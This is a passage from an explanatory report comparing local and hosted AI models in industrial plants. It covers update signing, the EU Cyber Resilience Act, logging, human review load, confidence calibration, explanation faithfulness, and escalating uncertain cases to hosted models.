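Few plants are likely to have depended on Fable 5 by then, because it was among Anthropic's newest models, but its suspension still matters as a precedent. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A plant outside the United States has to allow for US government decisions as well as its provider's. A small model already on the plant's own devices would have kept running through such an order, although export rules could restrict later updates.

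### What version pinning can guarantee

Version pinning means requesting one exact version of a model. Many providers offer a general name that always points to the newest version and a dated name that points to a fixed one. A plant that uses the dated name avoids unexpected model changes and can test the successor before switching.

Pinning the model version would not have prevented the 2025 faults at Anthropic, because they were outside the model. The provider can change its routing, compilers, chips and safety filters without changing the version name. A pinned version also stops working when the provider retires or suspends it. New drivers can change a local model's results too, but the plant can postpone installing them.

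A plant can watch for unannounced changes by sending the same set of test questions every day. If it had sent 200 a day during Anthropic's routing fault, one or two would have gone to the wrong servers at the original rate, and the answers might have looked like normal variation. At the peak rate, about 32 would have gone to the wrong servers. Since follow-up requests tended to reach the same server, the plant might also have seen no bad answers one day and many the next.

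Strict pinning can also do harm if it blocks security fixes. If a plant leaves a device unchanged for five years, the device's known weaknesses remain. The plant can ask vendors to supply security fixes separately from new models, so that installing a fix doesn't change how the system judges parts.

### Tampering and signed updates

Providers keep hosted models behind locks and guards, but a local device may sit in an unlocked cabinet, where a contractor could take out the memory card and copy the model or replace it with one that approves every part it inspects. However, a thief in one factory normally reaches only a few devices, while a break-in at the provider could affect every customer.

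However, an attacker may not need to visit the plant. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) lists weak default passwords, exposed management services and uneven vendor updates as common weaknesses of connected devices. Old devices often stay in use after the vendor has stopped supporting them, and some sites can't install a security fix quickly because of cost, certification or the need to keep running. The paper is a proposal without experiments, but these problems are well known. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over huge numbers of cameras and routers, largely by trying default passwords.

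Signing updates lets devices reject forged ones. The vendor computes a hash of the update file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a private key. Each device holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The device rejects an update if the signature is missing or the hash doesn't match.

A valid signature shows where the file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model works. Anyone who steals the private key can sign a harmful update for the entire fleet, so vendors should keep the key on separate hardware and require two people to approve its use.

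Signatures on updates don't protect a device whose memory card somebody has swapped. For that, the device needs secure start-up, usually called secure boot:

1. Code built into the chip, which nobody can rewrite, checks the signature on the bootloader.
2. The bootloader checks the operating system.
3. The operating system checks the inference program, the model and the settings.

Some cheap boards, including the Raspberry Pi 5, support secure boot, but engineers have to turn it on and manage the keys. If its checks stop at the operating system, an intruder can still replace the model file. Secure boot also doesn't prevent someone from copying an unencrypted model or putting tape over the camera.

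Security measures can also prevent rollback. An attacker might install an old, correctly signed version because it has a known weakness. Devices can block this by refusing any version below a minimum number, but if the vendor raises that number too early, the devices can't return to the old version when the new one fails. The vendor should therefore raise the minimum only after the new version has worked reliably across the fleet.

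Federated learning, which trains a model on the devices themselves, adds another risk because one compromised device can send harmful parameters that end up in everyone's model. Before such an update takes effect, Tolay would require checks on the participating devices, a local acceptance test and the ability to roll back.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

EU law will soon require manufacturers to provide much of this. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a network or another device, which includes most industrial computers and the AI software that companies sell for them. The manufacturer's duties generally don't apply to a plant that builds a model only for its own use, because the plant isn't selling a product.

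The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited weakness in its product, or of a severe security incident affecting it, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a weakness is due within 14 days after a fix is available, and the final report on an incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification. These duties also cover products that were already on the market.

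Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to supply security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Products that people normally use for longer, such as industrial controllers, should have longer support. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later.

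The Act makes automatic security updates the default where appropriate, but lets users opt out or postpone them. It does not require automatic installation at industrial sites, because lawmakers recognised that an unexpected update could disrupt them.

The Act's main duties generally don't cover products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. A plant that buys 200 edge devices in 2026 should therefore write the support period into the contract. It should also ask explicitly for model corrections, because the legal duty concerns security, and a model that misses more cracks after a change of steel supplier has no security fault.

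Hosted services fall under the Act when they are part of a product, for example when a smart camera needs its manufacturer's cloud service to work. A language model that a plant rents separately usually doesn't count as part of a product. The five-year minimum therefore does little to protect the plant if a provider retires a hosted model, and the plant has to rely on its contract for that too.

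## Monitoring and human oversight of local and hosted models

People have to notice a model's fault before they can correct it. A plant that runs a model locally can inspect everything the model does, but only if it keeps the records and has people to read them. The provider of a hosted model usually has more records and specialists, but the plant sees only part of what happens.

### Records needed to reconstruct a decision

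Suppose a customer returns a cracked part three weeks after an inspection model passed it. To find out why the model passed it, an engineer needs several records of that decision.

| Record | What it can show | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Input picture | Whether the crack was visible to the camera | 500 kilobytes |
| Output and confidence | Whether the part passed narrowly or easily | a few bytes |
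| Versions of the model, threshold and preparation software | Whether a recent update was to blame | tens of bytes |
| Time and station | Which device judged the part | tens of bytes |
| Operator's action | Whether a person overruled the model | tens of bytes |

CISA advises plants to log inputs, outputs and times, and to give the AI system its own identity in the logs so that nobody mistakes its actions for those of a person or another machine. The clocks also have to be accurate, because on a belt moving at one metre per second, a two-second error would match a log entry to a part two metres from the right one.

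Everything except the picture fits in about 200 bytes for each part. A line that makes 100,000 parts a day therefore produces 20 megabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of pictures daily. A 32 GB memory card could hold more than four years of the text but only 15 hours of the pictures. Uploading the pictures is no easier, because 200 such stations sharing a 100-megabit-per-second connection would need more than nine days to send one day's worth.

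A local system therefore has to discard most of its pictures. If it keeps pictures of the roughly 1,000 parts rejected each day and a random 1 per cent of the rest, it stores only about 1 GB a day. But the model passed the cracked part, so there is only a 1 per cent chance that the system kept its picture. Keeping every picture that scored just below the alarm threshold would preserve those of defects the model narrowly missed, but not those of defects it confidently passed. A 1-terabyte drive would hold every picture for 20 days, one day less than this case required.

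Smaller devices have to discard even more. A vibration sensor that takes 10,000 two-byte readings a second would fill the 2 MB of storage on a Raspberry Pi Pico in 100 seconds, so the Pico can keep only summaries, such as the strength of each frequency. Tolay suggests that a gateway should preserve event records for devices that can't keep their own.

Records from an operator assistant are small because they are text, but they need to include the instructions, any manual pages the system retrieved and the sampling settings. Without these, an engineer can see what the assistant answered but can't rerun the request. With these records and a copy of the exact model file, the owner of a local model can rerun the request years later, which a plant can't do with a hosted model that the provider has retired.

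### What a plant can see of a hosted model

A hosted provider receives every input, so it can log them all in one place if its contracts and privacy rules allow. It can also compare data across customers. A fault that affects one plant once a week may show up hundreds of times a day across the service.

With a hosted model, the plant can keep its own copy of each request and answer, so its basic record can be as good as with a local model. But the plant usually can't see how the provider routes requests, which filters it applies or how it tests changes. During Anthropic's faults in 2025, a customer could have found the bad answers in its log but not their cause.

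The contract can fill some of these gaps. CISA recommends clauses on audits, access controls and incident response, and it wants vendors to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. It wants the same openness from companies that build AI into plant equipment, including a list of the software components and where the models run. A sealed device from a vendor that withholds this information could be as hard to inspect as a hosted model, even though it is installed at the plant.

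### Sending records out without opening a way in

Central monitoring of local devices requires sending some records off site, and a careless connection could give an intruder a route to the machines. CISA prefers push-based transfer, in which the plant sends data out and the receiving system has no standing access to the plant's network. A plant could set it up like this:

1. Each device sends its records to a server inside the plant.
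2. The server removes anything the outside system doesn't need, such as recipes or full pictures.
3. It pushes the remaining files to a staging buffer, a separate machine between the plant network and the business network.
4. The buffer logs each file, so that staff can check what has left.
5. The monitoring system collects the files from the buffer and never connects to the plant.

An ordinary internet connection carries replies back into the plant, even when the plant opens the connection. A data diode is stricter because its hardware can send data in only one direction. The sender gets no confirmation that a file has arrived, so it should number the files to help the receiver spot missing ones. The plant also needs another way to receive updates.

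Push-based transfer protects the machines, but the records can still be valuable to an attacker. CISA is most concerned about engineering data, such as network diagrams and control logic, because it stays useful for years. A temperature or pressure reading normally matters only briefly, but a model trained on such readings can retain traces of them for much longer. Storing data from many sites in one place also helps anyone who steals it plan a more precise attack. A plant that keeps its model local to protect a secret process should be careful about what it sends to a monitoring service.

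### Review load, fatigue and lost skills

Having people make the final decision takes time. In the earlier inspection-line example, model A rejects about 993 parts a day and model B about 1,978. If a person spends 30 seconds on each:

993 × 30 seconds = about 8.3 hours a day

1,978 × 30 seconds = about 16.5 hours a day

Checking model A's alerts takes roughly one full shift, and checking model B's takes roughly two. If the line runs around the clock, model B produces an alert every 44 seconds on average, which leaves the inspector 14 seconds between checks.

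Half of model A's alerts are false, and so are three quarters of model B's. An inspector who keeps finding good parts may start to expect them and look less carefully, a problem known as alarm fatigue. If the inspector wrongly cleared 5 per cent of the defective parts that model A catches, about 25 defective parts a day would get through, five times as many as the model itself misses. At $500 each, they would cost over $12,000 a day.

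CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human mistakes. In its generator example, each alarm must include enough context for the operator to act on it. For the inspection line, that context could be the picture with the suspect area marked.

Too few alerts can also be a problem, because operators may lose their manual skills. CISA recommends training them to check the model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. On the inspection line, staff could judge 100 randomly chosen parts a day without seeing the model's answer. This would take 50 minutes, keep them in practice and provide an independent check of the model.

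### How much an audit can prove

After 30 days, the inspectors would have checked 3,000 parts. If they found no errors, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence comes from:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = about 0.1 per cent

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of items checked. It works only if the sample is random and the checkers judge the items correctly.

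Pooling results across a fleet can hide a bad device. Suppose a company has 200 devices and checks 15 parts from each. One device makes errors on 5 per cent of parts and the others make none. The fleet's overall error rate is 0.025 per cent, so a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent would be true. But there is a 46 per cent chance that the 15 parts checked from the bad device would include no errors. To rule out a 5 per cent error rate on each device, the company would have to check 59 parts from every device, or 11,800 in total, and find no errors. It could begin with stations whose alert rates differ from the rest. A hosted model also needs checks by station, because each station has its own camera and lighting.

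Random audits are also poor at finding rare misses. Model A misses about 5 defective parts among the 99,000 it passes each day. A sample of 3,000 passed parts would have about a 14 per cent chance of including at least one, and for model B the chance would be 37 per cent. A clean audit therefore couldn't show which model the plant had. Testing with known defective parts is much more informative. If a plant puts 300 of them through the station and the model detects them all, its miss rate for those kinds of defect is probably below 1 per cent.

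### Less room for a second check

A second model can also catch errors by checking the first, but on a small device the two compete for memory and time. Two 8-billion-parameter language models won't fit on an 8 GB board, even at 4 bits. Two small inspection models would fit easily, but they might be too slow. At ten pictures a second, the device has 100 milliseconds for each picture. EfficientAD could run twice in 70 milliseconds, but DINOSaur takes 92 milliseconds to run once, which leaves too little time for a second check.

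A language model can also check itself. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model generate several versions of an answer and treated disagreement between them as a sign that the answer was invented. On 400 answers, 64 of them false, the method scored an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. It did better than the six alternatives tested, but it would still miss many false answers or block many true ones.

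Generating extra versions of an answer would be a serious problem on cheap hardware. At 2 tokens per second, five more versions of a 100-token answer would add over four minutes. A data centre can generate the versions at the same time on different processors, although the customer still pays for them.

### Less reliable confidence scores

A plant can reduce its review load by having people check only the cases where the model is unsure. This works if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. The test used 100 photographs of food, both unaltered and with added faults such as blur, glare and low light.

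In the table, error detection is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the tokens in its answer.

| Version | Accuracy | Error detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 16 bits | 90.4% | 0.95 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4 bits | 88.8% | 0.80 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4 bits | 93.5% | 0.98 |

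Quantizing the small model lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points but made its confidence much less useful. Ferdous set a threshold at which each model would answer 90 per cent of the clean photos and leave the rest to a person. Under severe glare, the small 4-bit model gave wrong answers to 12 per cent of all photos with enough confidence to avoid review. The 7-billion-parameter version answered only 44 per cent of the photos but got all of those right.

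The larger 4-bit model needs about as much memory for its parameters as the smaller one at 16 bits, so Ferdous recommends using memory for more parameters instead of higher precision. That seems reasonable, but with 100 photos and about 90 per cent accuracy, each condition typically had only about ten errors to detect. The study also covers only one model family. All three versions lost accuracy in very low light, where a separate check of image quality would be safer than a confidence threshold.

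The models' stated confidence scored 0.56 to 0.69, much worse than the token probabilities, and the small 4-bit model often gave no number. The better performance of token probabilities is an argument for open local models, because customers can't see these probabilities for many hosted models.

Calibration error, a common measure of how closely confidence matches accuracy, would not have revealed this problem. The 16-bit model's stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.011 but an error-detection score of 0.56. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 90 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a plant can't use its scores to decide which answers to check.

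Research on whether quantization worsens calibration is mixed. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that 4-bit versions have a higher calibration error and that adjusting their scores afterwards can help. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found no consistent harm, and sometimes an improvement, in models that handle pictures and text. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence changed little, but higher confidence did not reliably mean higher accuracy.

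A plant can use extra computation to get better scores. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, simulated a simple 4-bit quantization of a 0.6-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice questions. Averaging its answers over four orders of the options cut the calibration error from 0.33 to 0.09. But four passes at 4 bits read slightly more data from memory than one pass at 16 bits, so the averaging cancelled the saving in memory traffic, although the model still took up less space.

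Setting thresholds carefully may be a cheaper solution. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical method that chose which questions each model should answer so that the error rate stayed below 10 per cent. The limit held for three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, although quantization made at least one of them answer fewer questions. If a plant's model answered fewer questions, people would have more cases to review, but there would not necessarily be more undetected errors.

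### Poorer explanations

Reviewers may also want to know why a model gave its answer. A language model can write a plausible explanation that isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what determined the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) compared 75 models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* and found that larger ones gave more faithful explanations.

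*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) measured faithfulness by asking models to change a text just enough to reverse their own decision about it. If the decision stayed the same, the model had misjudged what its decision depended on. Across ten models from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. When prompted to identify their reasons first, models made edits that looked more like human reasoning but reversed the decision less often.

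A different test suggests that size matters less beyond a certain point. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed one model's explanation to five other models and asked them to predict what the first would do in a similar case. They called an explanation highly misleading if it led all five to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1 per cent for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 12.9 per cent for a 1-billion one, compared with about 6 to 9 per cent for larger models. It showed no clear trend with size among the leading hosted models. The two results may differ partly because Kalyvas and colleagues' test also requires the model to write a successful edit, which is probably harder for a small model.

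Quantization seems to matter less than size. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found that quantization reduced the quality of models' explanations by up to 4.4 per cent and their faithfulness by up to 3.9 per cent. Ratings of the explanations by 48 people fell by up to 8.5 per cent. The smallest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so the effect on models that fit the cheapest boards is unknown.

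A plant can run its own version of these tests. If an assistant attributes a pump failure to a high temperature reading, an engineer can change the reading to a normal one and ask again. If the diagnosis stays the same, it probably wasn't based on the temperature.

The usual way to explain an image model's result is with a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affected the result. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), heatmaps of silicon wafers matched compact defects well but were scattered for some ring-shaped ones. They also often highlighted the wafer's edge, regardless of the defect.

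Moderate pruning may improve heatmaps. *Smaller is Better* (2025) reports that pruning made them clearer and more faithful for traffic-sign models. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) found that some became sharper with up to about 30 per cent of the weights removed, but noisier at 50 to 70 per cent. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that removing 95 per cent of the weights left heatmaps of medical images blurred or nearly blank under some pruning methods, while a method that used gradients to choose the weights kept them usable. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) shows that a heatmap can get worse while the model still classifies correctly, so measuring accuracy may not reveal the problem.

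### Who is responsible for each check

A company that installs a language model on a local device instead of using a provider's service takes on many of the provider's safety duties. Zhou and colleagues, from the University of Texas and the chip maker AMD, note that a model run independently may lack the controls that surround a hosted one. In their system, the installing company's software decides whether to accept each request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence for an answer, and whether to release the answer.

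For each decision, the system records the rule it applied, the evidence it used, the outcome and the time. An engineer investigating a bad answer can then see whether the software accepted a request it should have refused or released an answer that the manual didn't support.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The system blocked 88 per cent of 200 harmful requests, compared with 69 per cent for the model alone. It also refused 10.5 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1.5 per cent. A maintenance team might well stop using an assistant that refused one legitimate question in ten. The system correctly handled 498 of a broader set of 600 cases that the researchers assembled.

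Checks that didn't work together performed worse in two tests. In the first, the software recorded a rejection but let the request continue, and the share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 81.5 to 54 per cent. A log is therefore no substitute for a control that can stop the process. In the second, the final check could no longer see the documents behind an answer. The share of its decisions that were right fell from 96 to 69.5 per cent, and it blocked about a third of all answers.

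These tests used general requests, not questions from an industrial plant, and no human auditors tried to use the records. The division of duties still applies to industrial assistants.

| Duty | Local model run by the plant | Rented hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests and answers | Plant or its contractor | Mainly the provider |
| Keeping records | Plant | Both, but each sees only part |
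| Testing a new version | Plant | Provider first, then the plant |
| Reviewing alerts | Plant | Plant |
| Keeping people safe | Plant | Plant |

Equipment suppliers and contractors complicate oversight. CISA advises companies to define in advance the roles of everyone involved, including the model's maker and installer, to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. A small plant without AI specialists may be better off paying a provider to do some of the oversight than taking on duties it can't perform.

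### Switching the model off

The owner of a local model can decide when to stop it. A technician can disconnect one faulty station while the other 199 keep running, and engineers can restore an older version of the model and keep the faulty version for investigation. A plant can also stop using a hosted model by no longer sending it requests, but it can't restore a version the provider has withdrawn.

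Owning the hardware doesn't guarantee that the operator can turn the AI off, because a vendor may build the feature into a machine so that only the vendor can disable it. CISA tells buyers to specify when they can disable AI features and to keep that control with the operator. The plant also has to name people on every shift who may turn the AI off, and the process needs a way to continue under conventional control.

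Tolay proposes a further limit for AI systems that block suspicious network traffic. Every automatic action would expire after a set time and be easy to reverse. If the model wrongly cut off a machine during the night shift, the connection would return even if nobody noticed the mistake. Stricter rules would apply to critical equipment such as industrial controllers.

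## Sending difficult cases from a local model to a hosted one

Escalation, in which a local model passes difficult cases to a hosted one, depends on identifying those cases. Most systems identify them using the local model's own confidence. This method works for some tasks, but it misses errors the model makes with high confidence.

### How the threshold sets the error rate

*Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule. The local model answers if the highest probability it assigns to any answer is at least γ, a threshold between 0 and 1. Otherwise the case goes to the hosted model. With a threshold of 0.90, a weld inspection station would accept a local result of "sound" at 0.97 and send one at 0.72 to the hosted model.

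Coverage is the share of cases that the local model answers, and selective error is its error rate on those cases. If c is the coverage, then:

total error = c × selective error + (1 − c) × hosted model's error on escalated cases

Suppose the local model keeps 90 per cent of cases and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, while the hosted model gets 4 per cent of the rest wrong:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%

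The hosted model has the higher error rate only because it receives the hard cases. The local model would get 25 per cent of those wrong, so its total error rate would be 3.4 per cent if it handled every case.

A higher threshold lowers the selective error but escalates more cases. The table extends the example to a production line that makes 10,000 parts a day. It assumes that the two models do equally well on the easiest 70 per cent of parts, and that on the next 20 per cent the local model is wrong about 3.5 per cent of parts and the hosted model is wrong about 1.5 per cent.

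| Coverage | Selective error | Total error | Parts escalated per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 0 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1,000 |
| 70% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3,000 |
| 0% | – | 0.9% | 10,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from escalating the first 1,000 parts. Escalating three times as many removes another 0.4 points, and escalating all of them brings no further improvement.

These results depend on the confidence scores being informative. If the plant escalated a random 10 per cent of parts, total error would fall only from 3.4 to about 3.2 per cent.

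### Mistakes that never escalate

At 90 per cent coverage, the line makes 130 errors a day, and the local model makes 90 of them with high confidence. The hosted model never receives those 90 cases, so even a perfect hosted model would reduce the total error rate only to 0.9 per cent.

The rate of such mistakes depends partly on how engineers measure confidence. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight measures on eight language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Asking a model to state its confidence worked badly. Scores based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens did better, as did trained probes, small networks that use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. One 4-billion-parameter model nearly matched the hosted GPT-4o mini on the 20% of everyday physics questions where the small model's confidence was highest.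 But the study didn't test compressed models, which a plant would probably install.

How well a small model's confidence identifies the questions to send to a larger one also depends on the task. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) recorded the answers of small and larger models from three families, then calculated what would have happened if half the questions had gone to the larger model. Sending the half on which the small model was least confident beat choosing at random by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points on reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on sorting texts by topic. On a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, only one family improved, by about a point, because the small models were often highly confident when wrong.

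On the harder test, using hindsight to choose which half of the questions to send to the larger models would have raised accuracy to between 33 and 36 per cent, compared with 20 to 25 per cent when confidence determined the choice. The larger models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the study shows more about picking cases than about what a leading hosted model would add.

Hossen and colleagues also found that using a single threshold for four languages could make escalation rates differ by up to 30 percentage points between languages. A plant that inspects several products could have the same problem. Equal escalation quotas removed the gap with little loss of accuracy, but they would make less sense for a plant if one product is harder to inspect.

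Escalation worked better in educational assessment, according to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026). The small models' agreement with human labels was almost perfect on the decisions they kept but moderate or fair on the ones they escalated. The share of decisions escalated ranged from 7 per cent in one model family to 47 per cent in another, so a plant can't estimate what hosted answers will cost without testing its own model.

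Some small models show almost no uncertainty when they answer wrongly. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, had small models answer each question five times and escalated it if the answers varied too much. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 got 35 to 60 per cent of the questions wrong, but it gave the same wrong answers consistently, so those questions weren't escalated. Each test had only 20 to 50 questions. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a distilled 0.6-billion-parameter model that reported complete confidence while failing nearly half the time, so no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A different training method lowered its average confidence to about 0.3, but the researchers haven't yet tested the new version in an escalation system.

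Compression can make this worse. Ferdous found that a 4-bit version of a small vision model gave much less useful confidence scores. Confidence doesn't always fall sharply when compression damages a model. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) looked at questions that models had stopped answering correctly after compression. Confidence on them fell close to zero under two 2-bit methods but stayed around 0.4 under a third. It fell sharply only in some models whose accuracy had already collapsed, and an ordinary test would have found those models.

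An agent can also escalate when its tool calls fail or it runs out of steps, which requires no confidence score. In the cost-diagnosis tests by Wang and Woisetschläger, this rule would have caught about half of the Phi models' failures but few of the Qwen models'.

### Making the threshold more reliable

The simplest precaution is to set the threshold using the compressed model that the plant will install. This is why the error limit in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* held after quantization. Engineers can also try to preserve the confidence scores during compression. Many quantization methods use sample data to decide how to round the weights. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) recommends including more samples that the original model was unsure about.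 The best mixture varied with the kind of uncertainty the researchers wanted to preserve.

Huang and colleagues propose a stricter method. Their models return a set of possible labels, such as "porosity or crack", and the aim is for the local model's set to be as reliable as the hosted model would require:

1. Before installation, the hosted model scores the local model's answers on a reference collection.
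2. A second, simple model learns to predict those scores from the local model's output.
3. In operation, the device ranks new cases together with reference cases by predicted score.
4. It removes the lowest-ranked cases until the estimated share of unreliable answers among the rest is below a chosen limit. The new cases that remain stay local, and the others go to the hosted model.

On photographs in 100 classes, the local model was badly overconfident. The ordinary threshold rule generally missed its reliability target, while the new method met it. But the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the reference collection, so it can fail if the data drift. The guarantee also assumes that the hosted model's probabilities are correct. The tests ranked new cases in batches of 100. At ten pictures a second, each batch would take ten seconds to collect, which is too long for a reject gate.

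A plant can look for confident mistakes more directly by sending the hosted model a random sample of the cases the local model kept. If the example line sent 1 per cent of them, or 90 parts a day, the sample would contain about one confident mistake a day. Within a few weeks, this would show whether the selective error was still near 1 per cent, though it wouldn't correct many errors.

### Two complete systems

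*SWARM-LLM* (Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath, June 2026) describes a design that combines escalation with voting and is intended partly for factory assistants. A gateway estimates each question's difficulty from the uncertainty in a small model's answer. It accepts that answer if the question is easy and asks two more small models if it is moderately hard. Very hard questions, and any that a safety filter flags as risky, go to a hosted model with 70 billion parameters.

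The researchers compared this system with a single small model and with the hosted model alone. They measured accuracy on 20 easy and 20 hard questions, and used another 10 questions to test safety.

| Arrangement | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Overall accuracy | Average time | Questions sent to cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small model | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 22.5% | 1.05 s | 0% |
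| SWARM-LLM | 7 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 25.0% | 5.08 s | 28% |
| Hosted model only | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 47.5% | 4.47 s | 100% |

The system answered three more hard questions correctly than the small model but two fewer easy ones, for a net gain of one. Dahshan and colleagues describe the gain on hard questions as substantial. The system was slower than sending everything to the cloud because some questions went through the local steps first. The scoring was strict, since an answer counted as right only if it contained the exact expected text.

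The voting rule explains some of this. The software gave more weight to less uncertain models and accepted the leading answer if it had at least 30 per cent of the total weight. With three models voting, the leading answer always has at least a third of the weight, so the vote could never send a question to the cloud, even if all three models disagreed. The researchers chose this low threshold so that the system would use voting often. Their default of 60 per cent would normally require two models to agree.

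The system cut the number of questions that left the site by 72 per cent, but it sent 8 of the 10 safety questions to the cloud. Its filter is meant to flag personal information and other risks, and the system sends flagged questions to the hosted model whenever that model is available. A plant with a secret recipe would want flagged questions to stay on the local model.

In *SAEC*, Tian and Yang (2025) tested escalation on industrial images. Their system scores how complicated each image is, using measures such as edge density. Complicated images go straight to a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, and the small local model keeps a simple one only if it passes three confidence checks. The system classified 85.1 per cent of images correctly on a version of MVTec AD with about equal numbers of good and defective products.

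Part of that accuracy came from training the larger model on defects, without which accuracy fell by about 15 per cent. Removing the division of work raised running time by 11 per cent and energy use by 15 per cent, but Tian and Yang report no loss of accuracy. Their local model alone scored 51.5 per cent, hardly better than chance, so the system would have no useful fallback during an outage.

*AIVD* (2026) describes a similar inspection system with delays about 15 per cent shorter than those of earlier edge-cloud designs.

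SWARM-LLM and SAEC were tested in the laboratory, without field problems such as a dirty lens or an impatient operator. Dahshan and colleagues ran all three small models on one desktop computer but called a real hosted model over the internet. Tian and Yang used a server processor as the "edge" and a data-centre graphics processor as the "cloud", and they report no network delay.

### When the link fails

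If the link fails and the local model answers every case, the example line's total error rises from 1.3 to 3.4 per cent. The line could instead hold the uncertain parts, which make up 10 per cent of the total. Over a six-hour outage, this would delay 250 parts and avoid about 50 wrong decisions. The delay seems worthwhile for expensive castings but not for bottle caps.

A higher threshold gives no protection during an outage. The local model makes the same errors whether it normally keeps 70 or 90 per cent of cases, but at 70 per cent the line would have to hold three times as many parts. Drift can have a similar effect. If a new supplier's steel makes 30 per cent of parts uncertain instead of 10, the plant depends on the link for three times as many decisions.

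A slow link can be harder to handle than a dead one, because the system may keep waiting for an answer. On the reject gate described earlier, an escalated picture passes through both models in about 228 milliseconds, within the 500 available. With a 10-megabit connection it would take 588 milliseconds, and the part would already have passed the arm. The software therefore needs a deadline for each case and a fixed action if it passes. After several missed deadlines, it should stop escalating and test the link periodically. SWARM-LLM's design falls back on the small models when the cloud is unavailable, but Dahshan and colleagues report no test with the connection cut.

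### Other ways to handle uncertain cases

Several local models can vote on a case without an outside connection. If three models each misjudge 10 per cent of parts and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. But models that share a camera and training data will often misjudge the same parts. If half of each model's errors come from images that all three misjudge, the majority is wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time. Voting helps most when the models work differently or use different sensors.

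A plant server can take escalated cases without using the internet, although it shares the plant's network and power supply. Chen and colleagues say one server works well when a compressed model fits in memory with enough room for the conversations in progress. In *HARISSA* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answers first, and the system checks its answer to decide whether to pass the question to a 9-billion and then a 27-billion version. This scored 81.8 per cent on medical questions, compared with 77.3 per cent when the system chose a model before seeing any answer. Using the largest model for every question scored about 88 per cent, so a plant with a fast enough server may do better without the smaller models.

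People can also review the uncertain cases. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a 4.2-million-parameter classifier that identified a scratch with 77.5 per cent confidence. This was below its threshold, so the system sent the part for human review. A reviewer can pick up the part and turn it over, and doesn't need an internet connection. But checking 1,000 parts a day at 30 seconds each would fill a shift.

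Delayed cloud review doesn't hold up the line, because the local model decides every case immediately and the device stores pictures of the uncertain ones for the hosted model to check later. The example line would have 1,000 such pictures a day, or 500 megabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can upload in 40 seconds. The local model would misjudge about 250 of these parts, and the review would reduce the errors to about 40. Delayed review works only if the parts are still on site and staff can match each one to its picture. It doesn't help with decisions that take effect immediately, such as changing a machine's speed.

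### When dividing the work is worthwhile

Sending uncertain cases to a hosted model combines the strengths of local and hosted models when those cases can wait and the local model rarely makes confident mistakes. Weld inspection can meet both conditions if there is room to set parts aside. A maintenance assistant may meet the first, since a technician can often wait a few minutes for a better answer, but the evidence on small language models gives less reason to expect that its confident mistakes will be rare.

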